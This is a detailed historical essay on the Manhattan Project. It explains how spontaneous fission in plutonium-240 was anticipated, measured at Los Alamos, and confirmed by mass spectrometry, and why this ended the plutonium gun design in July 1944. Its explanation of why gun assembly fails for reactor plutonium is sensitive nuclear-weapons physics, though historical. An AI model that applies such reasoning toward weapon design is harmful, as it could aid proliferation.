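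Seaborg suggested in 1951 that an odd nucleus might have a radius about one per cent larger than an even one, which would weaken the repulsion. Later physicists have explained the effect differently. As a nucleus stretches, the energy levels of its particles shift and cross. *Spontaneous fission half-lives for heavy and super-heavy nuclei from phenomenological models* (2025) explains that a pair can change levels at a crossing, but a single particle generally cannot, because it must conserve its spin and parity. The single particle may have to stay in a level whose energy is rising, which effectively raises the barrier. Rodríguez-Guzmán and Robledo (2017), in *Microscopic description of fission in odd-mass uranium and plutonium nuclei*, add that the odd particle weakens the pairing among the others. The nucleus then resists changes of shape more strongly, as if it were heavier, and tunnels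 less easily. Their calculations reproduce the longer half-lives of odd nuclei, but changing the pairing strength by a few per cent can shift a predicted half-life by several powers of ten.

Theory was a much poorer guide during the war. In his survey of the wartime work, Segrè still called the influence of the odd isotopes' spin on the barrier "an open question". He also listed predictions by the physicist L. Turner, who had scaled his calculation to give the right fission rate for uranium-238. For Pu-239, the calculated rate was about two million times too high. Calculations of this kind were too unreliable to decide whether a gun would work, so the laboratory had good reason to trust its counts.

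### Why purification could not help

The two isotopes behave alike chemically because reactions depend on an atom's electrons, and a neutral atom has as many electrons as protons. When a chemist dissolves plutonium and adds a reagent that makes it settle out as a solid, the isotopes settle out together. The extra neutron makes a Pu-240 atom about 0.4 per cent heavier, but using that difference to separate the isotopes would have required a huge plant of the kind the Manhattan Project was building at Oak Ridge for uranium.

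The chemists' purity tests also missed Pu-240 because they looked for other elements. A batch could meet every limit on light impurities and still contain too much Pu-240 for the gun design to work.

### The wrong sample

The fission counts set an upper limit on the Pu-240 in the cyclotron plutonium. Even if Pu-240 had caused all 12 fissions that the group eventually recorded, it would have made up only about 22 parts per million of the sample. The true share was probably lower, because Pu-239 must have caused some of the fissions.

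A surviving 2.77-microgram sample provides weaker evidence. It turned up at Berkeley in 2008 with a placard tracing it to Seaborg's wartime laboratory. Physics Today's *Tiny plutonium sample proven to come from Manhattan Project* (2015) reports that researchers found none of the americium that Pu-241 decays into, which is consistent with very light neutron exposure. But Pu-241 requires a third neutron, so under light exposure its amount grows with the cube of the exposure. A sample could therefore contain some Pu-240 but no detectable americium.

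A larger cyclotron sample would not have exposed the problem. Suppose that the Pu-240 share was one part per million and that pure Pu-239 fissions 36 times per gram per hour. The Pu-240 then adds fewer than 2 fissions, for a total of about 38. If the group had made a hundred times as much plutonium by placing more uranium around the same neutron source, it would have counted about 1,200 fissions in the same time instead of 12. The statistical uncertainty would have fallen from nearly 30 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the measured rate would still have been about 38 fissions per gram per hour, which was wrong for Hanford's plutonium.

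Longer exposure would have raised the fission rate, but not by enough to detect in cyclotron plutonium. In this example, doubling the exposure raises the total rate from about 38 to about 39. A tenfold increase raises it to 53, which a count of a dozen or so fissions could not reliably distinguish from 38. A hundredfold increase raises it to about 200, which would be an obvious change.

The main trouble was therefore the sample's low Pu-240 content rather than its small size. If one per cent of the plutonium were Pu-240, a film of 20 micrograms would produce a fission about every three hours, compared with one in two months for the cyclotron material. Measuring such a film for a day or two would have settled the question, which even a much larger amount of cyclotron plutonium could not have done.

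Segrè's group correctly measured a mixture that was almost entirely Pu-239. The mistake was to treat the result as a property of plutonium in general, when it depended on how many neutrons the material had been exposed to. Measuring more of the same cyclotron plutonium would have reduced the random error but not this bias.

A physicist in 1943 could have derived the growth of Pu-240 by hand and estimated its share of the plutonium from the planned exposure and a rough value for b. But nobody knew the rate at which Pu-240 fissions.

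## Who expected Pu-240 before it was found?

Seaborg wrote in November 1942 that a reactor might make an appreciable amount of Pu-240, and in 1943 several researchers pointed out that even one per cent could endanger the gun. Many accounts of Thin Man make Pu-240 sound like a complete surprise because they begin in the spring of 1944. Hoddeson and Westfall open with the graduate students in their cabin, and the Nuclear Museum goes straight from Segrè's first reactor sample to the abandonment of the gun.

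### The alarm over impurities

The project's first scare about stray neutrons concerned light elements. Around the start of November 1942, Seaborg, who led the plutonium chemists in Chicago, wrote to Oppenheimer about the extreme purity that plutonium would need. In his reply, which arrived on 9 November, Oppenheimer gave a rough figure for the purity and asked, "Is this hopeless?" If it was, he expected to have to redesign the bomb in a less efficient form. Two days later, Seaborg told Compton that the problem was very difficult but that enough capable chemists could solve it. *History of Met Lab Section C-I, April 1942 to April 1943* (Seaborg 1977) describes these events in a day-by-day account, which Seaborg reconstructed from notebooks, letters and minutes because he had kept no diary.

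Over lunch on 14 November, Wallace Akers told James Conant, his counterpart on the committee overseeing the project, that the British physicist James Chadwick had concluded that plutonium's alpha particles made it unusable in a bomb. Conant, the committee's chairman, told Groves, who asked Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and McMillan for an opinion. They answered that the chemists could reach the necessary purity.

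This didn't satisfy Conant, who compared their figures with Chadwick's. He and Groves appointed another committee, led by the chemical engineer Warren Lewis, to review the whole plutonium programme. In a memorandum of 20 November, Conant called the episode embarrassing and urged his colleagues to look for "other hidden and forgotten factors which should be brought to light now".

Spontaneous fission was still on the agenda on 19 November, when Compton included "spontaneous neutrons" from plutonium among the points to discuss with the Lewis committee. But when the Chicago scientists met on 25 November to estimate the project's prospects, they talked mostly about impurities. Samuel Allison, a physicist, gave the chemists a ten per cent chance of solving the purity problem within two years, while Seaborg gave them an even chance within six months. Compton then listed seven problems facing the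 project, multiplied the chances of solving each and arrived at 52 per cent for the whole. His list included purification, at 85 per cent, but had no separate entry for other isotopes of plutonium. Three days later Allison wrote to Conant that purification had a high probability of success, a much more optimistic view than he had given at the meeting.

The Lewis committee met in Chicago on Thanksgiving Day, and by 4 December the laboratory knew that the committee had approved the plutonium work. According to Gosling, the committee also gave first priority to gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235.

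A large purity programme followed. Hammel (2000), a Los Alamos metallurgist, recalls in his memoir *The Taming of “49”* that in May 1943 a second committee under Lewis gave the final purification to Los Alamos. Charles Thomas of the Monsanto chemical company coordinated this work across the project and helped plan the nearly dust-free laboratory that the chemists occupied that December. They aimed to limit impurities of the lightest elements to a few parts in ten million. They had to change the equipment as well as the chemistry, because a crucible made of light elements could contaminate the metal melted in it. *Technical Review to August 1944* describes a large subsidiary programme to develop heat-resistant materials from heavy elements.

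The chemists planned to check their success by counting the neutrons from the finished plutonium. This would also have exposed Pu-240, since a neutron counter counts neutrons from any source. But Fermi, who was building the first pile, thought it would take about ten grams of plutonium to give an observable number of neutrons. Segrè's group could look for fissions in a film of plutonium half a million times lighter.

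### Seaborg's notebook

On the day of Conant's lunch with Akers, Seaborg wrote in his notebook that Pu-239 in a reactor "may absorb a sufficient number of neutrons to form an appreciable amount" of Pu-240. He thought the new isotope, or a decay product of it, might be useful for atomic power. He planned to look for Pu-240 in material from the reactor, and to bombard pure Pu-239 with neutrons to see what formed. The entry, as Seaborg reproduces it, has nothing about spontaneous fission or predetonation, although he had been worrying about stray neutrons for at least two weeks.

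Gosling writes that Seaborg had warned that prolonged irradiation would produce Pu-240 and increase the danger of predetonation, but gives no date or document. The notebook confirms that Seaborg foresaw the isotope, but not that he saw the danger in November 1942. He may have raised the danger later. He did not mention it in a long interview with the writer Stephane Groueff, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, though he talked freely about sceptics he had proved wrong. This omission is weak evidence, since Groueff was asking mainly about the chemical separation of plutonium from uranium.

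### The warnings of 1943 and 1944

On 17 June 1943 Los Alamos received word of French work on spontaneous fission in polonium, the radioactive element that the designers planned to use in the neutron source that would start the chain reaction at the right moment. *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission* attributes the study to Frédéric Joliot and Pierre Auger in occupied Paris. Auger was in America by November 1942, when Seaborg attended a dinner in Chicago where Auger spoke, so he must have done his part of the work earlier, or he may only have passed on the news.

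The reported rate was high enough to rule out using polonium in the source, and a similar rate in plutonium might have ruled out the plutonium bomb. Oppenheimer and the governing board thought the figure was too high and suspected impurities in the polonium. A week later, Segrè's group obtained a reassuring limit of 18 fissions per gram per hour for cyclotron plutonium. The French report was a warning about spontaneous fission in general, and the laboratory responded by measuring plutonium that contained almost no Pu-240.

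The warning closest to the real problem came at about the same time. According to the same article, several researchers suggested that reactor plutonium might contain Pu-240, that this isotope was likely to fission spontaneously, and that one per cent of it would make predetonation much more likely if its fission rate was high. The article does not name the researchers or cite a document from 1943, so it is hard to tell how firmly they held this view or how many people heard it.

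By the spring of 1944 physicists at Los Alamos had also learned that Pu-239 often captures a slow neutron without splitting and becomes Pu-240. *Technical Review to August 1944* treats this as good news for the bomb. Earlier experimenters had divided the number of neutrons released by the number absorbed, including those that caused no fission. Capture matters less at the high neutron energies in a bomb, so each absorbed neutron would on average release more neutrons there than they had thought. The official history's account of this work does not mention how the same captures would affect plutonium left in a reactor.

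### What could they have calculated?

The danger depended on the share of Pu-240 multiplied by its fission rate. The first of these was within reach. As the previous section showed, the ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 is bE/2, where E is the exposure and b is the chance per unit of exposure that Pu-239 captures a neutron and survives. The concentration of plutonium in the uranium is aE, where a is the chance that uranium-238 captures a neutron. Replacing E gives:

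Pu-240 / Pu-239 = ½ × (b/a) × (plutonium per unit of uranium)

Later measurements put b/a at a little over 100. The table applies the formula, with b/a rounded to 100, to three concentrations in Seaborg's history. One is from a chart of the planned extraction process that he drew the day before his notebook entry. The last column uses the fission rate that physicists later measured for Pu-240.

| Source of plutonium | Plutonium per ton of uranium | Estimated share of Pu-240 | Pu-240 fissions per gram of plutonium per hour |
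|---|---|---|---|
| Sample requested from Fermi's first pile | 1 milligram | 0.05 parts per million | 0.08 |
| Berkeley cyclotron, April to June 1942 | about 4 milligrams | 0.2 parts per million | 0.3 |
| Planned extraction process | 100 grams | 0.5 per cent | 8,000 |

These figures are rough, partly because a cyclotron's neutrons have different energies from a reactor's, but they show that a share near one per cent was a reasonable guess for the production reactors. They also show that a sample from a reactor would not have been enough by itself. Seaborg wanted the milligram from Fermi's pile to practise purification. If Segrè's group had tested it for fission, it would have looked even safer than the cyclotron plutonium, because its exposure was to be lighter.

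The main unknown was how often Pu-240 would fission. If it made up one per cent of the plutonium, it had to fission about 1,800 times per gram per hour to add 18 fissions per gram of plutonium per hour, which equalled the limit the laboratory had accepted. If it had fissioned as rarely as uranium-238, about 25 times, it would have added a quarter of one fission and nobody would have noticed. The rate turned out to be 1.66 million. A physicist in 1943 who expected Pu-240 to fission more readily than Pu-239 was right, but the theory was too poor to predict whether it would do so ten times as often or tens of thousands of times as often.

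Seaborg's plan to bombard pure Pu-239 would have been a direct way to test for Pu-240 sooner, but the cyclotron was too weak. By the same estimate, a sample left among the uranium for the whole Berkeley run would have contained only about 0.4 parts per million of Pu-240 at the end.

Pu-238, like Pu-240, has an even number of neutrons, so it could have offered an indirect clue. When Seaborg moved to Chicago in April 1942, he brought a report on a search for spontaneous fission in Pu-238. Chemists then put its half-life at 50 years, against 20,000 for Pu-239, which would make it about 400 times as radioactive. A film of a twentieth of a microgram would have given off about as many alpha particles as the 20-microgram films of Pu-239 that Segrè's chambers could handle. At the spontaneous fission rate chemists found after the war, that film would have produced several fissions a day. That would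 have strongly suggested that Pu-240 was dangerous as well. The early searchers presumably had far less Pu-238 than this, since its fission rate was still unknown when Segrè's group began studying reactor plutonium.

### What was the surprise?

Writers on the discovery disagree about what was unexpected. Hammel writes that Segrè's group "confirmed the expectation of many nuclear physicists" that Hanford plutonium would contain substantial amounts of Pu-240. But Bernstein maintains that physicists expected high rates of spontaneous fission and were surprised by how much Pu-240 the reactor plutonium contained.

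Bernstein's version is hard to reconcile with the numbers. If physicists had expected Pu-240 to have a fission rate near the true one, about eleven parts per million of it would have been enough to produce 18 fissions per gram per hour. They could have trusted the gun only if they had also expected almost no Pu-240, and both Seaborg's notebook and the suggestion of one per cent are evidence against that. Bernstein may have meant "high" loosely, since he also calls the rate of uranium-238 high, though it is tens of thousands of times lower than that of Pu-240.

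Hammel was at Los Alamos, but he worked on the metallurgical side and wrote his account more than half a century later. He could easily have remembered a worry as an expectation because it had come true. His account does fit the documents on one point, that people foresaw the isotope.

*Technical Review to August 1944* was written soon after the events and is more cautious. It says that the designers expected plutonium to have a high neutron background and then discovered a "still higher neutron background in plutonium than had been anticipated". This account doesn't separate the share of Pu-240 from its fission rate, but it fits the other evidence best. The laboratory knew that plutonium would be troublesome, and some of its members suspected Pu-240, but nobody had been able to put a number on the warnings, and the size of the effect still came as a shock.

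### Why the gun kept its place

Until the reactors supplied heavily exposed plutonium, the laboratory could not test its suspicion about Pu-240, and the spontaneous fission rate it had measured favoured the gun. Dropping the gun in 1943 because of an isotope that nobody had yet observed would have meant replacing a method that artillery engineers understood with implosion, which nobody had made work.

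The chemists' experience also gave people reason to trust very small samples. In the Voices of the Manhattan Project interview, Seaborg recalls that his group tested the separation process on micrograms of plutonium and that DuPont then scaled it up about a billion times. Some colleagues bet that it would fail, but at Hanford it was soon recovering more than 90 per cent of the plutonium. The chemists had tested it at the same plutonium concentration as in the plant, so that little but the volume would change. Segrè's group could not match its samples to Hanford's in this way, because the property that mattered was exposure, which only a reactor could provide.

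The laboratory paid some attention to the danger of a high neutron background. *Technical Review to August 1944* gives implosion's short assembly time as its first recognised advantage over the gun, especially for plutonium. Even so, implosion was a standby for the first six months. Its priority rose after October 1943, when the governing board decided to strengthen it, and by the end of the year it had caught up with the gun. The official history attributes this to advantages that theorists had found in implosion itself and does not list Pu-240 as a reason.

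The laboratory could have responded more strongly to the warnings of 1943 by putting more people on implosion sooner, in case the gun failed, while continuing to develop the gun. It did not need to know the fission rate of Pu-240 to do this, but it would have had to take engineers and workshops from a gun programme that still looked sound. Its most useful precaution came out of the polonium scare. The governing board had given Segrè's group what it needed to continue in Pajarito Canyon, so the group already had quiet chambers, and people who knew how to use them, when reactor plutonium arrived for testing.

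## What did reactor plutonium show in 1944?

Reactor plutonium fissioned spontaneously more often than Los Alamos had expected from the cyclotron samples, and the rate rose with neutron exposure. The first sample, from the pilot reactor at Clinton, reached Los Alamos on 5 April 1944, according to *Atomic number 94*, Grant's (2021) chronology of the element. Hoddeson and Westfall describe Segrè's students puzzling that spring over a "startling oscilloscope trace" from a piece of plutonium.

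In *Isotopic Constitution of Plutonium*, a wartime laboratory report, Bartlett, Swinehart and Thompson calculated from production records that the Clinton plutonium that reached Los Alamos in October 1944 contained 282 parts per million of Pu-240. At the fission rate physicists later measured for Pu-240, this plutonium would have had about 500 fissions per gram per hour, compared with the limit of 18 that Segrè's group had set for cyclotron plutonium. Samples from the spring may have had a lower rate if they had received less exposure.

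At 500 fissions per gram per hour, a 20-microgram film produces one fission about every four days. As Clinton supplied more material, the group used its metal screens to raise the safe film size to about 500 micrograms. A film of that size would produce about six fissions a day, compared with about three a week from the same amount of cyclotron plutonium.

A higher fission rate was a problem for the gun design, and how serious a problem depended on the cause. If reactor plutonium had a higher rate than cyclotron plutonium regardless of how long the uranium was irradiated, Hanford's product would be about the same as Clinton's. If the extra fissions came from Pu-240, Hanford's would be far worse, because the uranium there would receive many more neutrons before the chemists extracted the plutonium.

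### Fermi's explanation

Enrico Fermi suggested that Pu-240 was responsible, according to Bartlett and colleagues. They credit the first experimental support to Chamberlain, Farwell and Segrè, who described it in report LAMS-131. Farwell later wrote a fuller account, *Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium* (LA-490, dated April 1946). According to notes added to that account, LAMS-131 reported the discovery of Pu-240 and gave a rough estimate of its fission rate.

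The main clue was that the fission rate per gram of plutonium rose in proportion to the neutron exposure. Electrical interference or overlapping alpha pulses would not produce this pattern, since neither depends on how long the uranium stayed in the reactor. The pattern also fit Pu-240, which forms when a uranium nucleus absorbs two neutrons, because its share of the plutonium grows in proportion to the exposure. The share of a nucleus that needs only one neutron would stay constant, and the share of one that needs three would grow with the square of the exposure.

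To estimate the fission rate of pure Pu-240, the group needed to know how much of it a sample contained. Nobody could measure this yet, so physicists calculated it from the sample's neutron exposure and the chance that Pu-239 captures a neutron without splitting. For example, if the calculated share is 100 parts per million and the sample produces 160 more fissions per gram per hour than cyclotron plutonium, dividing 160 by 0.0001 gives 1.6 million fissions per gram per hour for pure Pu-240. This was the group's original estimate, and the final value was about 4 per cent higher.

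Because these reports were secret, the discovery has a different date in the open literature. The National Nuclear Data Center's *240Pu* credits the identification to a 1949 paper by James and colleagues, who made the isotope by firing alpha particles at uranium. They acknowledged a private communication from Chamberlain, Farwell and Segrè. Even in 1950, the published version of Segrè's summary listed spontaneous fission in Pu-240 as "observed", without a number.

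### From Clinton to Hanford

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first nuclear test, says that Segrè's experiments began to cast doubt on Thin Man in the spring of 1944 and that the laboratory confirmed the results in July. This work all used plutonium from Clinton. Hanford's first production reactor started up on 26 September, ten weeks after the project gave up the plutonium gun, and its first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945.

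In July 1944 nobody had seen any plutonium from Hanford, so Los Alamos had to predict what it would be like. Several accounts get this wrong. *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) attributes the July decision to spontaneous fission in "Hanford-supplied plutonium", and *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) says that the troublesome plutonium came from Hanford's B reactor. Both papers are by Los Alamos's own specialists, but the mistake is easy to make because the decision was about Hanford's plutonium.

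Clinton's plutonium, like the cyclotron's, was a small-scale sample of what Hanford would produce. It was a much better sample, because Clinton's uranium went through the same process as Hanford's, but it had received far less neutron exposure than Hanford's plutonium would. Even Clinton's October plutonium contained only about 0.03 per cent Pu-240, while a batch of Hanford's production plutonium later contained 1.10 per cent, more than thirty times as much.

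The extrapolation can be reconstructed from figures that became available slightly later. The October plutonium's calculated share of 282 parts per million corresponds to about 4 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium. The extraction process planned in 1942 assumed 100 grams per ton, or 25 times as much. If the share of Pu-240 rises in proportion, it becomes:

25 × 282 parts per million ≈ 0.7 per cent

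Pu-240 undergoes 1.6 million fissions per gram per hour, so each gram of the plutonium would then produce about 11,000 fissions an hour. That is more than 600 times the limit that had reassured the laboratory in June 1943.

This calculation could have been wrong in two ways. The neutrons at Hanford might have had different energies from those at Clinton, which would have changed how often each isotope captured them. This risk was small because both reactors used uranium in graphite. By Farwell's later figures, the chance that uranium-238 captures a neutron differed by only about 4 per cent between them. Pu-240 might also have absorbed neutrons so readily that its share levelled off before reaching 0.7 per cent. This was harder to rule out in advance, but Pu-240 would have had to disappear extremely fast for Hanford's plutonium to have as low a spontaneous fission rate as the cyclotron's.

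The 1943 extrapolation had been much weaker because it assumed that exposure made no difference. In 1944 the physicists had seen the fission rate rise with exposure, and they had an explanation they could use to predict how the rise should continue. They still had to extrapolate well beyond their data, but they knew that the rate would increase with further exposure.

Most of the direct evidence for Pu-240 came after the decision:

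| Evidence | Date |
|---|---|
| High fission rate in Clinton plutonium | Spring 1944, confirmed in July |
| Pu-240 detected by its mass | After 28 October 1944 |
| First Hanford plutonium at Los Alamos | February 1945 |
| Fission rate of Pu-238, and a limit for element 95 | By the end of 1945 |
| Comparison of nineteen Hanford samples | By April 1946 |

LAMS-131 is harder to date. Bartlett and colleagues cite it, so it predates their report, but it may not have been finished by July. The laboratory could have relied instead on the fission counts and Fermi's explanation of them.

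### Weighing the atoms

Robert Bacher, who led the laboratory's Physics Division, pointed out that a mass spectrometer could check the explanation independently. This instrument removes electrons from atoms and sends the resulting ions through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of heavier ions less, so a detector can count each isotope separately. If Fermi was right, the results would include a small peak at mass 240 next to the large one at 239.

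Bartlett and colleagues adapted a machine designed for uranium hexafluoride, which vaporises easily. Plutonium had no known compound that was nearly as volatile, and the best candidate absorbed so much water that it would have spoiled the vacuum. After practising with mercury and tin, they vaporised plutonium metal in a tiny tantalum crucible heated to between 1,100 and 1,300 °C. The first run used 71 milligrams of plutonium and was short because the vapour left a film of metal on the glass insulators, which then began to conduct electricity.

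They found a peak at mass 240 and estimated the Pu-240 content at 330 parts per million, give or take 50. A calculation from Clinton's production records gave 282. They called the agreement fortuitous because the run had been brief and the current unsteady. They also considered whether the peak might come from Pu-239 atoms that had each picked up a hydrogen atom, which would also have a mass of 240. They planned to test for this by freezing the water vapour out of the apparatus.

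Even this preliminary measurement is enough to correct a recent error. Nagamiya (2026) writes in *The Atomic Bomb* that Segrè's group reported in April 1944 that about 18 to 20 per cent of reactor plutonium was Pu-240. The October 1944 plutonium contained about one five-hundredth of that. At 18 per cent, each gram would have produced some 300,000 fissions an hour and a 20-microgram film about six, so detecting them would not have taken months of counting.

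In *Isotopic Constitution of Plutonium: II*, Bartlett and Swinehart reported better measurements. They added metal shields to protect the insulators and lined the crucible with a material that molten plutonium does not wet. These changes let them run the machine for about 100 hours between cleanings instead of one hour. They also checked that the main isotope had a mass of 239 by comparing the plutonium peaks with those of tin.

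Their most informative samples were of plutonium that chemists had extracted and physicists had then put back into a reactor. This raised the exposure without the need to wait for more plutonium to form. Every plutonium nucleus received the whole of the second exposure, whereas plutonium forming in fresh uranium receives half the exposure on average, so the share of Pu-240 rose faster.

One such sample, re-irradiated at Clinton, at first produced a background peak in the spectrometer at every mass over a wide range, including 240, which made the share of Pu-240 look too high. The background came from something in the sample and faded as the plutonium continued to evaporate. Bartlett and Swinehart waited until the ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 settled and then averaged 20 readings. In the four samples they measured, this ratio ranged from 0.118 to about 1.11 per cent. The spread also makes the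 hydrogen explanation unlikely, because the number of atoms that picked up hydrogen would depend on the water in the apparatus and not on the plutonium's history in a reactor.

Farwell could now calculate the fission rate of pure Pu-240 from two separate measurements. The spectrometer gave the share of Pu-240 in a sample and the ionization chamber gave the sample's fission rate:

| Sample | Share of Pu-240 | Fissions per gram per hour | Result for pure Pu-240 |
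|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium re-irradiated at Clinton | 0.118 ± 0.008% | 1,950 ± 200 | 1.65 million |
| Hanford production plutonium | 1.10 ± 0.02% | 18,200 ± 1,000 | 1.65 million |

(The last fission rate is blurred in the public scan of the report and can be mistaken for 16,200, but 1.10 per cent of 1.65 million is 18,150.)

A third sample, re-irradiated at Hanford, contained about 0.65 per cent Pu-240. The average for all three samples was 1.66 million fissions per hour per gram of Pu-240, which Farwell considered accurate to 5 per cent. The Clinton result is uncertain by about 12 per cent, so its exact match with the Hanford result is partly luck. Still, the Hanford plutonium had more than nine times as much Pu-240 as the Clinton plutonium and more than nine times as many fissions. Any other source of the fissions would have had to increase in proportion to Pu-240.

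### Other suspects

Pu-238 could have done that. In a reactor, a fast neutron sometimes knocks a neutron out of uranium-238 instead of being absorbed. The remaining nucleus decays into neptunium-237, which can absorb another neutron and then decay into Pu-238. This route also takes two neutrons, so the share of Pu-238 grows in proportion to the exposure, as the share of Pu-240 does. Comparing samples with different exposures therefore could not distinguish the two isotopes.

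The group therefore measured the fission rate of Pu-238 directly. Seaborg supplied a sample made with a particle accelerator, and the physicists prepared three films, each containing a few hundredths of a microgram of Pu-238. They counted 144 fissions in 830 hours, which gave a rate of 7.7 million per gram per hour with a probable error of 15 per cent. A laboratory accident had mixed about 450 times as much Pu-239 into the sample, but Farwell calculated that Pu-240 in this contaminant could have caused at most about two of the fissions.

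Gram for gram, then, Pu-238 was an even worse contaminant than Pu-240, with 4.6 times as many fissions. What cleared it was its scarcity. From the yield of neptunium-237 in reactors, Farwell estimated that there was only about 0.7 grams of Pu-238 for every kilogram of Pu-240. Its contribution was therefore:

0.0007 × 4.6 ≈ 0.3 per cent of the fissions from Pu-240

Pu-238 alone could account for all the fissions only if it were about 300 times as abundant as he estimated. An error that large is very unlikely, and the spectrometer's results also point to Pu-240.

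Elements 95 and 96, later named americium and curium, could also have caused the fissions. They form after three or four neutron captures, so if they had caused many of the fissions, the fission rate would have risen much faster than the neutron exposure. Farwell saw no such excess in the more heavily exposed plutonium. The group also tested an isotope of element 95 and recorded three fissions in 2,700 hours. Even if all three were genuine, the isotope's fission rate was about a tenth of Pu-240's, and reactor plutonium contained much less of it than of Pu-240.

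Segrè and Wiegand ran another experiment that supports identifying the pulses as fissions. They recorded the energies of the fragments a plutonium sample produced by itself, then exposed the same sample to slow neutrons and recorded the energies again. The two energy distributions were very similar. If the extra pulses had come from overlapping alpha particles, there would have been no reason for their energies to match those of fissions caused by neutrons.

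### Hanford's own plutonium

Hanford's plutonium let the laboratory test its prediction over a wide range of exposures. Farwell analysed nineteen samples over several months. For each one, Hanford supplied the concentration of plutonium in the uranium when it left the reactor, a measure of exposure, and the ionization chambers gave the fission rate. Counting was much quicker than with cyclotron plutonium, from which the group had recorded 12 fissions in about 10,000 hours. It now usually recorded 200 to 500 on each of two or three films.

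The least exposed sample came from uranium with about 26 parts per million of plutonium and the most exposed from uranium with 233, about nine times as much. Farwell's figures for Pu-240, which he calculated from the fission rates, rose from 0.17 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, a little over ninefold, as expected for a substance that takes two neutrons to form. The fission rate per gram would have been the same in all the samples if the substance responsible took only one neutron to form, and would have risen almost eightyfold if it took three.

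Farwell summarised the results in one formula:

Pu-240 / Pu-239 = 70.9 × (Pu-239 / uranium)

The number 70.9 is the average for the nineteen samples, and most of the individual values were within about a tenth of it. Theory predicts the same quantity from the chances of neutron capture. It is half the ratio between the chance for Pu-239 and the chance for uranium-238, with the correction of about 14 per cent for uneven exposure in the fuel rods. With the values in the notes added to Farwell's report, this gives:

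½ × (463 / 3.70) × 1.14 ≈ 71.3

The report's own figure, before rounding, is 71.4, less than one per cent above the measured value.

This agreement looks better than it is, and the notes call it "closer than one has a right to expect". Farwell's original calculation implied a number between about 56 and 65, as much as a fifth below the measurement. After the laboratory printed the report, Samuel Allison and Fermi suggested changes. The revised calculation took better account of certain neutron energies at which Pu-239 captures neutrons especially readily, which raised its capture figure by nearly a quarter. The revision had a sound physical basis and used separate data, but the physicists already knew the answer they were trying to match. The measured number also depends on the fission rate of pure Pu-240, which was uncertain by 5 per cent, and on Hanford's measurements of plutonium concentration,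 which might have contained fairly large errors.

The steady rise in the fission rate is more convincing than the match between 70.9 and 71.4, because it doesn't depend on these adjustments. An error in the assumed fission rate of Pu-240 would change every sample's calculated share by the same proportion, but the shares would still rise in a straight line with plutonium concentration.

The samples also show that the 1944 extrapolation had a large margin for error. At 1.66 million fissions per hour per gram of Pu-240, the nineteen samples ranged from about 2,800 to about 27,000 fissions per hour per gram of plutonium. The reconstructed prediction of 11,000 falls well inside that range. Even the least exposed sample had more than 150 times the rate that Los Alamos had set as a limit for cyclotron plutonium. The laboratory could therefore have overestimated Hanford's Pu-240 several times over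 and still been right that Hanford plutonium would have a far higher spontaneous fission rate than cyclotron plutonium.

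## Why was the plutonium gun cancelled and not repaired?

The leaders of the Manhattan Project cancelled the plutonium gun because every remedy they considered either fell far short or would have taken too long. They made the decision in Chicago on 17 July 1944.

### The meeting in Chicago

On Monday 17 July, most of the business at the Metallurgical Laboratory was about making plutonium purer. Charles Thomas, who coordinated the purification work, held his monthly meeting with chemists from Chicago, Berkeley and Los Alamos, and James Conant joined a smaller session at three o'clock. According to *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg, 1992), those at the smaller session put off discussing the Chicago chemists' future work because they were waiting for "important decisions" due on Wednesday. At least some of them apparently knew that a change was coming.

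That evening Arthur Compton gathered the Project Advisory Board, whose other members were Conant, Thomas, Enrico Fermi and the consultant Zay Jeffries. Compton had planned to discuss postwar research and a new type of reactor, but Oppenheimer announced that Segrè, Chamberlain and Farwell had strong evidence that plutonium from Clinton contained Pu-240, which fissioned spontaneously. The Board decided to disband Thomas's staff because purification could not remove the neutrons from spontaneous fission. Only the gun needed such extreme purity, so ending the purity programme implied ending the gun. The Department of Energy dates the decision to stop work on the gun to the same day.

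Seaborg missed the meeting because he had gone home with a migraine. His journal, like his earlier history of the Chicago chemists, is a later reconstruction in diary form, and its notes on meetings he missed include things he learned afterwards. It does not record what Conant said that evening, and it places General Groves in Chicago only on Thursday, so it is better evidence of what the Board decided than of how its members reacted.

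Fermi had himself suggested Pu-240 as the explanation, so Seaborg can't be right that the news came as a great shock to everyone. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview*, recorded in 1983, Bacher recalls that Groves knew too, because he received reports on the problem almost daily, but that Compton knew nothing about it until Bacher mentioned it on a visit to Chicago. Compton turned white and telephoned Groves, who agreed that Bacher could tell about half a dozen senior people. Bacher thought the news then spread through the laboratory in about 15 minutes.

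Bacher gives no date for this visit. If it came before 17 July, Compton already knew what Oppenheimer was going to announce. If it came in the same week, Bacher and Seaborg disagree about who told him. In either case, Compton, who headed the laboratory that had designed the reactors, learned of the problem well after Groves did.

On Wednesday Compton told his division heads that the project no longer needed extremely pure plutonium. Hogness, who ran the Chemistry Division, asked if he could tell his staff why, saying he was "thinking especially of Seaborg". Compton agreed that Seaborg should know, but wanted to tell as few people as possible. When Hogness came to his office, Seaborg said he had already worked out that Pu-240 must fission so often that its neutrons far outnumbered those from impurities. He added that since nobody had told him this, he was free to tell his men.

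Seaborg says that in a monthly report of March 1943, CK-514, he warned that plutonium might absorb neutrons and turn into Pu-240, and that spontaneous fission in the new isotope could seriously interfere with the intended use of plutonium. The report came about three months before the French report on polonium reached Los Alamos. This may well be the warning that Gosling mentions without a date. Seaborg describes his report without quoting it, so it is hard to judge how forcefully he put the warning.

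### When the work stopped

Oppenheimer was back at Los Alamos by 20 July, when he told the laboratory's administrative board that "all possible priority should be given to the implosion program". According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, he also directed the staff to do everything essential to the uranium gun.

*Technical Review to August 1944* puts the end of the plutonium gun in August. The official history divides its account of the laboratory at that month, when Oppenheimer reorganized the staff, but according to its preface the division is mainly for the writer's convenience. The July and August dates are consistent, because Oppenheimer changed the priorities in July and the laboratory formally set up its new divisions on 14 August.

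The change in Chicago was abrupt. On the Wednesday of Compton's announcement, chemists at a weekly conference heard that a new glass apparatus, which they had designed to cut light impurities to a tenth of the permitted level, would be ready by Friday. Of the 99 scientists in Seaborg's section, 31 worked on purification and metal production, and by Saturday one of them had accepted a job on another war contract. Within a few days Hogness planned to cut the Chemistry Division's academic staff from 235 to 150–160 by October. Pu-240 was only part of the reason, since Groves had already frozen staff numbers and asked for possible cuts.

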